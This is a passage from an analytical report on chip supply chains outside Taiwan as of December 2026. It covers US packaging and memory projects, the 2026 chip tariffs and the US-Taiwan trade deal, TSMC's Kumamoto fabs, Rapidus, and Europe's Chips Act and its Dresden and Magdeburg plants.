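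Micron's plans go further, because its American fabs will make memory dies. In December 2025 the company expected its first new fab in Boise, Idaho, to start producing wafers in mid-2027, and a second fab there to be running by the end of 2028. Its first New York fab has been delayed by about two years, to 2030, and the government now funds two projects in Idaho. Micron is therefore probably the unnamed CHIPS Act recipient that delayed two projects to make room for a faster one. Micron also plans to package HBM in the United States. Its long-term goal is to make 40 percent of its main type of memory in the country, but that includes memory for phones and ordinary computers.

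| Project | Work | Production start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix | Advanced packaging | No date |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | Packaging and testing for TSMC | 2028 |
| GlobalFoundries, Malta, New York | Interposers for CoWoS-S | First half of 2028 |
| SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | Stacking and packaging HBM | Second half of 2028 |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho | Memory dies | Mid-2027 and end of 2028 |

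*Latest dates found for each project. The announcements described here give no monthly volumes.*

### The packaging research that stalled

The CHIPS Act's research money was also meant to support the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program. In January 2025 the Commerce Department awarded $100 million each to three projects under the program.

Absolics planned to develop packages with a glass core. Glass stays flatter than the usual plastic-based materials when heated, so it could support larger packages with finer wiring. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, was to develop a substrate with a silicon core for joining and stacking different kinds of die. Arizona State University was to work on fan-out packaging, in which a manufacturer sets dies in a moulded disc and runs the wiring out past their edges. The university's project would have shared a site with the national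 technology centre's prototype factory, which the government also cancelled.

Commerce began reconsidering the awards in May 2025. It had paid one recipient about $11.3 million by then, but paid nothing for the milestones the recipient completed over the next ten months. That recipient stopped work in February 2026. Commerce terminated a second award in April 2026 before paying anything, and the third recipient had received no money either. In July officials were still deciding whether to change or cancel the two remaining awards, according to GAO.

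The main loss is in substrates. The United States has little capacity to make advanced ones, and two of the projects could have given it a new type to manufacture. Absolics may still do so because it has a separate CHIPS Act award of up to $75 million for a factory in Georgia.

### The scarcest step sets the limit

The number of AI processors that the world could finish without Taiwan depends on whichever step has the least capacity elsewhere. For a processor like Blackwell, it is the smallest of these amounts:

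- working dies divided by 2
- HBM stacks divided by 8
- CoWoS wafers multiplied by 16
- the number of processors for which there are substrates and testing machines

Suppose that plants outside Taiwan could supply 10,000 wafers of processor dies, 1.6 million HBM stacks and 3,000 CoWoS wafers a month. The dies would be enough for 240,000 processors and the memory for 200,000, but the packaging plants could finish only 48,000. Because packaging would limit output, doubling the number of fabs would add no processors, while doubling packaging capacity would add 48,000 a month.

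Counting only wafers therefore overstates how independent a country has become. In 2026 the Arizona fab makes Blackwell dies, but TSMC cannot finish any of them in the United States. Spending is also a poor measure of independence. TSMC's new packaging plants are a small part of its $265 billion plan, but without them or Amkor's plant, the AI chips from its Arizona fabs would still have to go abroad for packaging.

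The limit is less rigid over several years. Designers can adapt a processor to EMIB, or use ordinary memory and accept lower performance. The bottleneck will also change as new plants open. If Amkor and TSMC build enough CoWoS capacity in Arizona, the next shortage could be in substrates or HBM, and some suppliers of both are in Taiwan too.

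## Chip tariffs and the 2026 agreement between the United States and Taiwan

Grants and tax credits make it cheaper to produce chips in the United States. A tariff could have a similar effect by making imported chips more expensive, and the Trump administration has used the threat of one to win investment promises from Taiwan. As of 5 December 2026, however, the only chip tariff in force covered a few AI processors, most of them on their way to China.

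### The first tariff

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department considers a threat to national security. Commerce began investigating chips, chipmaking machines and products that contain chips on 1 April 2025, and sent President Trump its report on 22 December. Commerce has not published the report, but Trump summarised its findings in a proclamation on 14 January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). According to the proclamation, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs.

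The Commerce Department recommended acting in two phases. In the first, the government would negotiate with chipmaking countries and immediately put a 25 percent tariff on "a very narrow category" of chips. After the talks, it would impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. The 25 percent tariff took effect on 15 January.

It applies to three customs categories for computer processing units and parts. Within them, importers owe the tariff only on products that are, or contain, a logic chip in one of two ranges:

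| Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

*Ranges and intended targets from the law firm White & Case.*

Total processing performance, a measure from US export rules, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

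Importers can avoid the tariff even on these chips by declaring one of seven uses in the United States:

- data centres
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer products outside data centres, including personal computers, gaming and cars
- civil industry outside data centres, such as factory robots
- the public sector

The Commerce Secretary can add other uses.

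The first tariff applies almost only to chips that companies import in order to re-export. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* links it to a new licensing system for sales to China. Nvidia and AMD must bring the chips to the United States for independent testing before they can get a licence, and the tariff is due on arrival. Trump had earlier demanded a 25 percent fee on these sales. The proclamation rules out the refunds that exporters can often claim on re-exported goods. The tariff is therefore mainly a charge on exports to China, and gives chipmakers little reason to build fabs in America.

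### Why most imports escaped it

In the first half of 2026, American buyers imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, a customs category that includes servers, and paid hardly any of this tariff. A 25 percent tariff on all of them would have come to about $36 billion. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, attributes the saving to the exception for data centres, which buy most of the expensive machines.

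The performance ranges probably mattered at least as much as the exception. Nvidia's Blackwell processors score above 30,000, far over the upper limit, so the tariff would not apply to servers built around them even without the exception. To tax the newest AI servers, Trump would have to widen the ranges as well as end the exception.

The proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to report by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-centre chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. According to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026), Commerce had still not published a report by 27 August, which left companies planning data centres unsure what their equipment would cost.

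### The second round

Trump has not issued the broader tariff. Politico reported in late August that officials were considering one that would also cover laptops, game consoles and servers, possibly with a separate rate and quota for each country. On 2 September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that a plan was being prepared and summarized its principle as "if you build here, you don't pay" (The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026)). Taiwan's cabinet noted on 26 November that the tariff had still not appeared.

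On 4 December, after the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, Trump threatened companies that have no American factories with tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). He had issued no formal order by the next day.

### What Taiwan promised and what it got

The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on trade and investment on 15 January 2026, the day the first tariff took effect. The two governments have no formal diplomatic relations, so the offices that serve as their unofficial embassies signed it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment.

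In return, the United States agreed to limit its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent, down from 20 percent. It set the same limit for its Section 232 tariffs on Taiwanese car parts and timber. It also promised to let companies building chip plants in the United States import a set quantity of chips free of any future Section 232 tariff.

The deal involves less new investment than the $500 billion that news reports often get by adding the two sums together. The second $250 billion is a limit on the loans Taiwan will guarantee, which means repaying the lender if the borrower cannot, and companies may not use all of it. The first $250 billion includes the $100 billion that TSMC had pledged in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. slashes Taiwan tariffs in new semiconductor trade deal*. At most $150 billion of the direct investment was new. If TSMC's additional $100 billion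 from July 2026 also counts, all other Taiwanese companies together would need to invest only $50 billion. The fact sheet gives no deadline for either sum.

### Legal status in both countries

The terms on chips are in the memorandum, and the 15 percent general tariff is in a separate Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the two sides reached in February 2026. Under this agreement, Taiwan will cut or remove 99 percent of its tariff barriers, and it plans to buy about $85 billion of American energy, aircraft, and power and industrial equipment between 2025 and 2029 (Office of the US Trade Representative, *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*).

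Before the trade agreement can enter into force, Taiwan's government has to submit it to the legislature, where opposition parties hold a majority. The USTR fact sheet mentions no vote in the US Congress. In June 2026 the legislature had not yet approved the agreement, and Taiwanese scholars warned that Washington might raise tariffs if it was rejected (Liberty Times' *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅* (2026)). Taiwan's cabinet described the agreement as signed in its 26 November statement but did not mention ratification, so it was probably not yet in force.

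Trump had imposed his general tariffs under an emergency-powers law, but the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not authorize them. The ruling ended the tariff that Taiwan had just negotiated down to 15 percent, and the administration began to rebuild it under other laws.

| Period | Legal basis | General tariff on Taiwanese goods |
|---|---|---|
| Before the January agreement | Emergency powers | 20% |
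| Agreed in early 2026 | Emergency powers | 15%, including normal duty |
| After the ruling, until 24 July 2026 | Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 | 10%, on top of normal duty |
| Since 24 July 2026 | Section 301 of the same act, over forced labour | 10%, including normal duty |
| Proposed for 2027 | Section 301, over excess factory capacity | Up to 15%, including normal duty |

*These rates mainly affect traditional industrial and farm goods. Sources: Tom's Hardware, USTR, 張 and 蕃新聞.*

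Taiwan has therefore paid less since July than the rate it agreed to, and more than 2,200 of its products are exempt. But Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun cautioned at the time that the 10 percent rate was not final (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)).

In November, USTR (2026) concluded that 14 economies, including Taiwan, had unfairly built up excess factory capacity. It proposed a tariff of up to 15 percent on Taiwan to replace the current 10 percent, with a hearing on 25 January 2027 (張, 2026, *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*). If talks with Taiwan go badly, USTR may consider 25 percent instead. The proposal would exempt chips, computers and servers, according to 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*.

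The Supreme Court's ruling did not affect Section 232, which is a different law. This matters greatly to Taiwan because chips and electronics make up more than 70 percent of its exports to the United States, and traditional goods a little over 20 percent. The cabinet says the memorandum has already secured Taiwan the most favourable treatment under any future chip tariff (蕃新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026)), but that tariff does not exist yet.

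### How the chip quota works

The U.S. Department of Commerce describes the quota as a multiple of the new American plant's planned capacity. During an approved construction period, a Taiwanese company may import 2.5 times that capacity without paying Section 232 duties. It would pay a reduced rate on imports above the quota. Once the plant is finished, the duty-free quota falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

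Suppose a company plans a fab in the United States for 20,000 wafers a month and uses its whole quota:

| | While building | Once finished |
|---|---|---|
| American production | 0 | 20,000 |
| Duty-free imports | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Total duty-free supply | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| American share | 0% | 40% |

*Wafers a month.*

Each wafer from the new fab replaces one duty-free import, so the company's American customers would have the same total untaxed supply after the fab opens. A company that opened its fab late could keep the larger import quota for longer, which is presumably why the memorandum limits that quota to an approved period.

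In September 2025 Lutnick proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs. Taiwan refused to move half of its US-bound production. In January 2026 Lutnick instead spoke of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain to the United States.

The quota would not achieve the first target by itself. For half of a company's American supply to be made in the United States, its duty-free imports could not exceed its American output, so the multiple would have to be 1 instead of 1.5. The second target covers more than the 40 percent in the example, although the two appear to match. The quota concerns only chips that enter the United States, whereas Lutnick was speaking of Taiwan's entire industry. If the company in the example also made 70,000 wafers a month in Taiwan for customers in other countries, its American fab would make 20,000 of its 120,000 wafers, or 17 percent.

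The quota may also be too generous to change TSMC's plans. PolicyRisk gives an unconfirmed target of 50,000 wafers a month for the company's second Arizona fab. Based on that capacity, TSMC could import 125,000 wafers a month duty-free while completing the fab, about three-quarters of its worldwide target for 3 nm production. Its other announced fabs would add to the quota.

Several practical rules are missing. TSMC's chips often enter the United States inside servers and phones that other companies import, so officials would have to decide how to count those chips and how TSMC could pass its quota on to customers. White & Case's lawyers note that the negotiators had not settled the country-of-origin rules. The rules will matter for the AI processors that TSMC makes in Arizona and packages in Taiwan, because these return to the United States as imports and might use up part of the quota.

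### What the quota is worth

The quota saves a company money only if the United States would otherwise tax its imports. Suppose each wafer in the example is worth $20,000. The 50,000 duty-free wafers a month would be worth $12 billion a year. With a 25 percent tariff, the quota would save $3 billion a year during construction and $1.8 billion a year afterwards. The savings over two years of construction would total $6 billion, close to the $7 billion that the federal tax credit could be worth on a $20 billion fab. The savings on AI processors would be larger, because the tariff would apply to the value of the finished chip.

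Most imported chips currently face no tariff, whether or not the company importing them builds in America, so the quota saves nothing on them. For now, it influences companies only to the extent that they expect a tariff later. That expectation can affect a decision about a fab, since the fab will run for decades. In January 2026, Lutnick tried to strengthen it by saying that Taiwanese companies that did not build in America would probably face a 100 percent tariff. But the second round of tariffs had still not arrived eleven months later, and each delay gives companies more reason to doubt that it will come.

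### The case for tariffs as leverage

Subsidies alone did little to persuade chip buyers to pay the premium for American production, which Mickle's sources put at over 25 percent. A tariff of about that size would make imports cost as much as American chips, so companies could buy the safer American supply without putting themselves at a disadvantage to their rivals. Unlike grants, it would also raise revenue for the government.

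Supporters can also point to results. TSMC has promised another $200 billion for Arizona since March 2025, while Trump was threatening tariffs. Taiwan's government agreed to back its companies' American investments with its own credit, and Apple turned to Intel during talks over chip tariffs. On this view, tariffs work best when the threat is enough and the government never has to collect them.

The timing of TSMC's expansion suggests that tariff threats contributed, but the AI boom and the larger tax credit could also explain much of it. The agreement with Taiwan is better evidence that threats work, since it explicitly exchanged investment for tariff relief. However, TSMC had already promised 40 percent of the direct investment.

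### The case against

A tariff can raise the price of imports much faster than companies can build fabs. Until TSMC's later Arizona fabs open, American buyers of its 3 nm and 2 nm chips would have few alternatives, and TSMC could probably pass most of the tariff on to them.

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In June 2026 it calculated that a 25 percent tariff on data-centre chips and equipment would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and reduce employment by 243,000 jobs. Companies would cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned data-centre capacity, Stan reported.

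The association's members would pay much of this tariff, so they have a strong interest in a high estimate, but the size is plausible. If imports of computer processing units continued at the rate of early 2026, a 25 percent tariff on all of them would come to about $72 billion a year. That money would go from data-centre companies to the Treasury, so the national loss would come from projects that companies abandoned or moved abroad. The estimate also depends on the government ending the data-centre exception without offering relief elsewhere. Under Lutnick's plan, companies whose suppliers build in America could avoid much of the cost.

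Tariffs might also make American fabs more expensive. The Section 232 investigation covered chipmaking machines, so Trump could tax those as well. TSMC's possible plant in Texas would need about $14 billion of machines. If TSMC imported them all, a 25 percent tariff could add about $3.5 billion to their price, nearly half of what the federal tax credit could be worth to the project.

Building faster requires workers and infrastructure as well as money. TSMC's finance chief said in July 2026 that the company faced "physical constraints" in Arizona, including shortages of construction workers and limited infrastructure. One industry analysis projects that the United States will be short of 127,000 to 157,000 chip and electronics workers by 2030. Both points appear in *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), a critical article in the Global Times, a Chinese state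 newspaper. The newspaper has an interest in discouraging the policy, but TSMC described the constraints itself. A higher tariff would do little to relieve them. China's government objects to the January agreement for a different reason, accusing the United States of using tariffs to hollow out Taiwan's industry.

Fabs also take longer to build than governments stay in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, before TSMC expects to finish most of its Arizona fabs and two years before its Texas plant would start production. His successor could drop the tariff, and the Supreme Court has already shown that tariffs can end sooner. A tax credit is safer for a company because it can generally keep its claim to the credit if it starts building the fab by the deadline.

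US export controls can defeat the purpose of a tariff threat, as in the case of the South Korean company SK hynix. Its subsidiary Solidigm planned to invest about $45 billion in two plants in Marcy, New York, to make NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and computers. Solidigm expected to fund them partly with profits from an expanded factory in Dalian, China, but the US government did not grant export licences for the American machines that factory needed. Solidigm has cancelled the New York plants, according to Lee. SK hynix is still building its memory packaging plant in Indiana, but now expects to begin mass production there in the second half of 2029, a year later than it first planned.

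## Programmes in Japan and Europe

Japan and the European Union have relied on subsidies to attract chip factories, without threatening tariffs as the United States has. By December 2026 Japan had one new TSMC plant in production using older processes and two projects under way for 3 nm and 2 nm chips. In Europe, TSMC and three partners expect to open an older-process plant in Dresden, Germany, at the end of 2027. Intel has cancelled the leading-edge fabs it planned for Magdeburg.

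### TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto

TSMC's first Japanese fab is in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu. TSMC owns 86.5 percent of the company that runs it, Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing. Sony's chip division, the car-parts maker Denso and Toyota hold the rest, and all three need the kinds of chip the plant was designed to make. The Japanese government promised up to ¥476 billion (about $3.5 billion at mid-2022 exchange rates), roughly 40 percent of the planned $8.6 billion cost.

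The fab opened on 24 February 2024, according to DIGITIMES's *Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing, Inc. (JASM)*, and began volume production that December. It does not make leading-edge chips. The original plan was for 55,000 wafers a month on processes from 12 nm to 28 nm. In October 2026 Japan's economy ministry, METI, approved a smaller plan of 45,000 wafers a month, all at 22 nm to 28 nm, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). Both figures are planned capacities, as TSMC does not publish the fab's output.

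The project has helped Kyushu's chip industry, though less than local firms hoped. Chip output there has risen 60 percent, but local companies have won only a limited share of the new spending, according to *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026).

Kumamoto, like Taiwan, is also prone to earthquakes. A magnitude 7 earthquake struck on 28 July 2026. By the next day, TSMC had restored the fab's utilities and resumed construction of its second plant (Chen, *TSMC: JASM utilities back to normal*, 2026). The first plant was running normally again within about a week (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake*, 2026). Production in Japan protects buyers against a blockade of Taiwan, and an earthquake is unlikely to stop fabs in both places at once.

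### Why Kumamoto was faster than Arizona

TSMC began building its Kumamoto fab in April 2022 and reached volume production 32 months later. Its first Arizona fab took about 43 months. Construction in Arizona started a year earlier, but both fabs began volume production in the same quarter.

The Kumamoto fab was easier to equip than a 4 nm fab. Kumamoto's processes do not need EUV lithography, and TSMC had been making 28 nm chips since 2011. A 4 nm fab needs more machines, and its wafers go through more steps, so engineers have more to install and adjust before production can start.

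Skilled workers were also easier to find than in Arizona, where a shortage of experienced workers was the main cause of delay. Kyushu has made chips for decades, and Sony runs an image-sensor factory beside the TSMC site. The main contractor, Kajima, built around the clock.

Japan's government also decided on its subsidy faster than the US did. METI approved it in June 2022, two months after construction began, while the US Commerce Department finalised TSMC's award 43 months after work started in Phoenix. The US delay probably made little difference to the first Arizona fab, because TSMC built it without waiting for the grant.

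The comparison favours Japan because the first Kumamoto plant uses a simpler process. The second Kumamoto plant, which will make 3 nm chips, allows a fairer comparison. TSMC started building it in October 2025 and plans to begin production in December 2028, 38 months later. That schedule is closer to the first Arizona fab's than to the first Kumamoto plant's, although TSMC also changed the second plant's design after construction had begun.

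### The revised second plant

TSMC originally planned to make 48,000 wafers a month at the second plant on processes from 6 nm to 12 nm, and some 40 nm chips. In February 2026 it switched the plant to 3 nm, which will make it a leading-edge fab and the first in Japan to make 3 nm chips. TSMC made the change because it expected more demand for AI chips, according to a Japanese newspaper report relayed by Newtalk. METI approved the new plan on 16 October.

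The first phase will have a capacity of 6,000 wafers a month, an eighth of the original figure and less than 4 percent of TSMC's worldwide target for its 3 nm process. METI says the capacity is lower because the plant will make higher-performance chips. The government had planned to give ¥732 billion for the earlier design, and METI has included a new sum in its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year. The plant's final size will depend on that sum, since TSMC intends to expand the plant if the government provides more money.

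Even 6,000 wafers a month could matter for AI. If TSMC used them all for processors as large as Nvidia's Blackwell, and each wafer again yielded enough working dies for 24 processors, the plant could supply about 144,000 processors a month. Packaging them would take about 9,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* that TSMC is expanding its advanced packaging work in Japan. Unless that work includes enough CoWoS capacity, AI chips from Kumamoto would have to go to Taiwan for packaging, as those from Arizona do.

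### Rapidus

Rapidus is Japan's attempt to build its own leading-edge foundry. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded it in 2022 with government backing. Japanese firms had fallen far behind in advanced logic chips, so Rapidus licensed a 2 nm process from IBM and sent engineers to IBM's research centre in Albany, New York, to learn it. Its fab is in Chitose, Hokkaido.

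The Japanese government is paying for most of the Rapidus project. It had committed about ¥1.7 trillion (roughly $11 billion) by 2025, and in November of that year it planned to raise the total to about ¥2.9 trillion by March 2028. Part of this money is equity. In June 2026 a state agency invested another $943 million, which brought Rapidus's total capital raised to ¥424.95 billion, or about $2.7 billion (Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026)). Japanese companies and banks supplied only about 40 percent of that capital, which suggests that private investors still see the project as very risky.

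Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025 and showed its first working 2 nm transistors that July. They use a gate-all-around design, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side to reduce leakage. TSMC, Intel and Samsung use the same general design in their newest processes. However, a foundry has to produce billions of such transistors that behave almost identically to make a processor.

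Rapidus is reportedly having trouble making working SRAM cells on its 2nm process (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). SRAM is the fast memory inside a processor, and each cell usually consists of six transistors that have to be closely matched. Foundries use large blocks of these cells as an early test of a new process, because the cells are densely packed and a faulty one is easy to locate. A foundry that cannot make reliable SRAM cannot make a useful processor. The report is unconfirmed, and Rapidus has declined to discuss its research.

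Rapidus aims to reach mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028. It repeated that target in November 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*). But on 3 December a Japanese news outlet reported that only its standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots, would meet that target. Rapidus now expects to mass-produce high-performance chips for AI data centres in fiscal 2028 or later, because the design kit for these chips is taking longer to develop (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*).

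Even the schedule for standard chips is tight. Rapidus had planned to offer the design kits by March 2027. Customers would then have seven to twelve months to finish their layouts, receive samples and approve them. A customer that needed a second round of samples would probably miss the start of production.

Rapidus's other difficulty is finding customers. In July 2026 it had 60 potential customers but no firm commitment to buy in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). Buyers have even less reason to take a chance on Rapidus than on Intel, which has made its own processors for decades. Rapidus hopes to attract them with faster delivery. Many fabs process wafers in batches at some steps, but Rapidus plans to process every wafer singly. This should shorten the wait for finished chips and give engineers more data for improving the yield, but it also makes large volumes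 harder to produce cheaply.

The case for spending so much on a newcomer is that Rapidus would be independent of TSMC. Like Intel, it could keep developing new processes if a war cut off TSMC's engineers in Taiwan. But Rapidus has to produce good chips in volume before this helps chip buyers, so Japan should not yet count it as capacity.

### Europe's 20 percent target

The European Chips Act came into force in September 2023, after a chip shortage had cut German car production to its 1975 level. Its main goal, taken from an earlier EU plan, was for Europe to make 20 percent of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips by 2030, measured by value.

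The target was confused from the start, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). The plan defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nm, and in 2020 the only two companies making even 5 nm chips were in Taiwan and South Korea. Yet the European Commission, the EU's executive, described the goal as doubling a European share of 10 percent. That 10 percent was European companies' share of revenue across the whole chip supply chain, most of which has nothing to do with making cutting-edge chips. The auditors estimated that Europe would have had to roughly quadruple its production capacity by 2030 to meet the target.

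The Commission also controls little of the money. The Act was meant to generate at least €43 billion of public and other policy-driven investment, with a similar amount from private companies. The Commission managed only about €4.5 billion of this. National governments provide most of the public money, and the Commission mainly decides whether their subsidies are legal. EU law restricts state aid that distorts competition, but under the Act the Commission can approve aid for a "first-of-a-kind" plant that brings something new to Europe. A plant that uses an older process can qualify if the process has an innovative element, such as lower energy use.

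This approach has increased investment. According to the Commission's own evaluation, reported in *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), the Commission approved aid for 11 projects worth more than €32 billion in public and private money, and annual chip investment rose to about five times its earlier level. Most of the plants had not started production when the review period ended in November 2025. The Commission expects European capacity to grow by 38 percent by 2030, but capacity elsewhere should grow about as fast, which would leave Europe's share at around 8 percent.

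### Where the forecast of 11.7 percent comes from

The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach 20 percent, and cited a forecast of 11.7 percent for 2030. The figure comes from a study by the research firm IDC for the Commission, which published the forecast in July 2024.

IDC's measure is the share of world chip-industry revenue that goes to companies with headquarters in the EU, according to a footnote in the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The total includes design software, chipmaking machines, materials and packaging as well as chips. If ASML sells more EUV machines to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, Europe's share rises even though Europe makes no more chips. A fab in Europe does not count towards the share if its owner is based outside the EU. The footnote cites an interim report of the same study, so the 2030 forecast presumably uses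 the same rule.

Intel withdrew from Germany after IDC made its forecast. heise online's *European chip production* argues that without the Intel plants Europe's share will be even lower. That is true of factory capacity but not of the 11.7 percent, because Intel is American and the rule excludes its revenue. The forecast of about 8 percent of capacity is a better guide to how many chips Europe could make without Taiwan. Neither figure shows how many of those chips would be leading-edge.

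The auditors had stronger reasons for their conclusion than IDC's forecast. ASML estimated in 2022 that Europe would need $264 billion of investment to reach 20 percent, about three times what the Act was supposed to generate. A fab takes four or five years to build, so plants approved in 2025 may not produce anything before 2030. A few companies also account for most of the money, so one cancellation can undo much of the plan. In September 2025 all 27 member governments called the target "unrealistic and too broad".

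### Dresden and Magdeburg

TSMC owns 70 percent of the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which is building the Dresden plant. Three of the region's main chip suppliers, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, own 10 percent each. The German government is providing €5 billion, about half the plant's cost. The plant will have a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month. It will use processes from 12 nm to 28 nm, so it will not make leading-edge chips. Its output will go mainly to European carmakers and industrial firms, according to 钛媒体's *台积电德国晶圆厂预计2027年底投产*.

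Construction of the German fab began in August 2024. The builders finished the main structure in September 2026, on schedule and within budget, the company's president said (Focus Taiwan, *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track*, 2026). Production should start at the end of 2027 (廖, *台積電ESMC估2027年底生產*, 2026). Reaching production would then take about 40 months, eight more than the first Kumamoto plant took for similar processes.

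Intel had a far more ambitious plan to build two leading-edge fabs in Magdeburg at a cost of more than €30 billion. In 2023 the German government promised €9.9 billion towards them. Intel put the project on hold in September 2024, when it was short of cash, and cancelled it in July 2025. Germany had not paid the subsidy, so taxpayers lost little directly. But Magdeburg made up more than a third of the €86 billion in public and private money that the auditors had counted for first-of-a-kind plants.

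Europe has some advanced chipmaking. Intel's fab in Leixlip, Ireland, has used EUV lithography since 2023 and makes processors on the Intel 4 and Intel 3 processes, which are roughly comparable with TSMC's 5 nm generation. The fab mostly makes Intel's own products, so European designers of other advanced chips still rely on fabs in Asia and the United States.

### What older chips protect

Modern cars use chips to control the engine, brakes, airbags and windows. Most of these are microcontrollers, sensors and power chips. Older processes make them more cheaply and are often more suitable, because the chips have to withstand heat, vibration and high voltages. Factory machines, medical devices and power grids use similar parts, as do most weapons, whose makers keep the same electronics in service for decades.

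Dresden and the first Kumamoto plant offer these industries real protection. Taiwan also makes large numbers of older chips, and lacking one can stop a production line just as lacking a processor can. When the Commission surveyed European companies in 2022, the 43 that replied expected most of their demand to be for chips of 65 nm to 90 nm. The European Court of Auditors also noted that Europe's main supply problems during the pandemic did not involve cutting-edge chips. Given these shortages, plants that make older chips were a better use of money than the official target implied.

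A plant can help a carmaker only if it already makes the right chip or can qualify a new one, which takes months. From 2028, the Commission will be able to order some subsidised plants to prioritise critical industries in a crisis, but the auditors questioned how well this would work because those industries use so many different chips.

The Dresden and Kumamoto fabs could not supply AI processors. Transistors made on a 28 nm process are much larger than those made on a 4 nm process and use more power. Blackwell's dies are already near the size limit for lithography, so a chipmaker could not enlarge them to fit the same circuits at 28 nm. It would have to divide the work among many slower chips, and moving data between them would waste time and electricity. The fabs could still help to keep AI server production going, because servers also contain chips made on older processes, such as those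 that regulate their power supply.

### Results for the money

| Plant | Process | Leading-edge? | Planned wafers per month | Production | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Kumamoto plant | 22–28 nm | No | 45,000 | Since December 2024 | Up to ¥476 billion |
| TSMC, second Kumamoto plant | 3 nm | Yes | 6,000 at first | December 2028 | Not settled; ¥732 billion for the earlier plan |
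| Rapidus, Chitose | 2 nm | Yes | No firm figure | October 2027 to March 2028; AI chips later | About ¥2.9 trillion planned |
| TSMC and partners, Dresden | 12–28 nm | No | 40,000 | End of 2027 | €5 billion |
| Intel, Magdeburg | Intel's newest processes | Yes | None | Cancelled | €9.9 billion promised, not paid |

*Status on 5 December 2026. Future dates are the companies' targets.*

Only the first Kumamoto plant and Dresden are similar enough to compare. Japan is paying about ¥10.6 million for each wafer of monthly capacity, which is €60,000 to €75,000 at exchange rates since 2022. Germany is paying €125,000, nearly twice as much. Dresden will also make 12 nm and 16 nm chips, which need more expensive equipment, so part of the extra money is for a more capable plant. Both figures are based on planned capacity, and either plant could end up producing less.

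The two programmes cannot be compared as a whole because Rapidus, which has taken the largest share of Japan's money, has not sold any mass-produced chips, and most of Europe's subsidised plants are still under construction. Japan has got further with its plans for leading-edge chips, but is taking the bigger financial risk. It has two such projects in progress, while the EU has lost its main one.

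### Europe's proposed successor law

The Commission proposed a second Chips Act on 3 June 2026. The European Parliament and the member governments were still considering it in late October, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), so the 2023 law remains in force.

The proposal responds to a weakness in the first Act, which subsidised factories but did little to find them customers. Public bodies buying equipment for essential services could consider the security of its chip supply as well as its price. The Commission would speed up permits and help chip buyers combine their orders. More kinds of project could win approval for state aid, including advanced packaging, materials and chipmaking machines.

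The European Commission gives the highest priority to a plant that would combine leading-edge fabrication with advanced packaging, mainly for AI chips. It suggests pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033, with mass production later. The proposal does not name a company to run the plant. The EU has no leading-edge foundry of its own, so it would need TSMC, Samsung or Intel to take part, or to license a process as Rapidus did. Demand is another obstacle. The Commission hopes that new European data centres will buy AI chips made in Europe, but their owners mostly want Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia decides where those are made.

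### Joint efforts among allies

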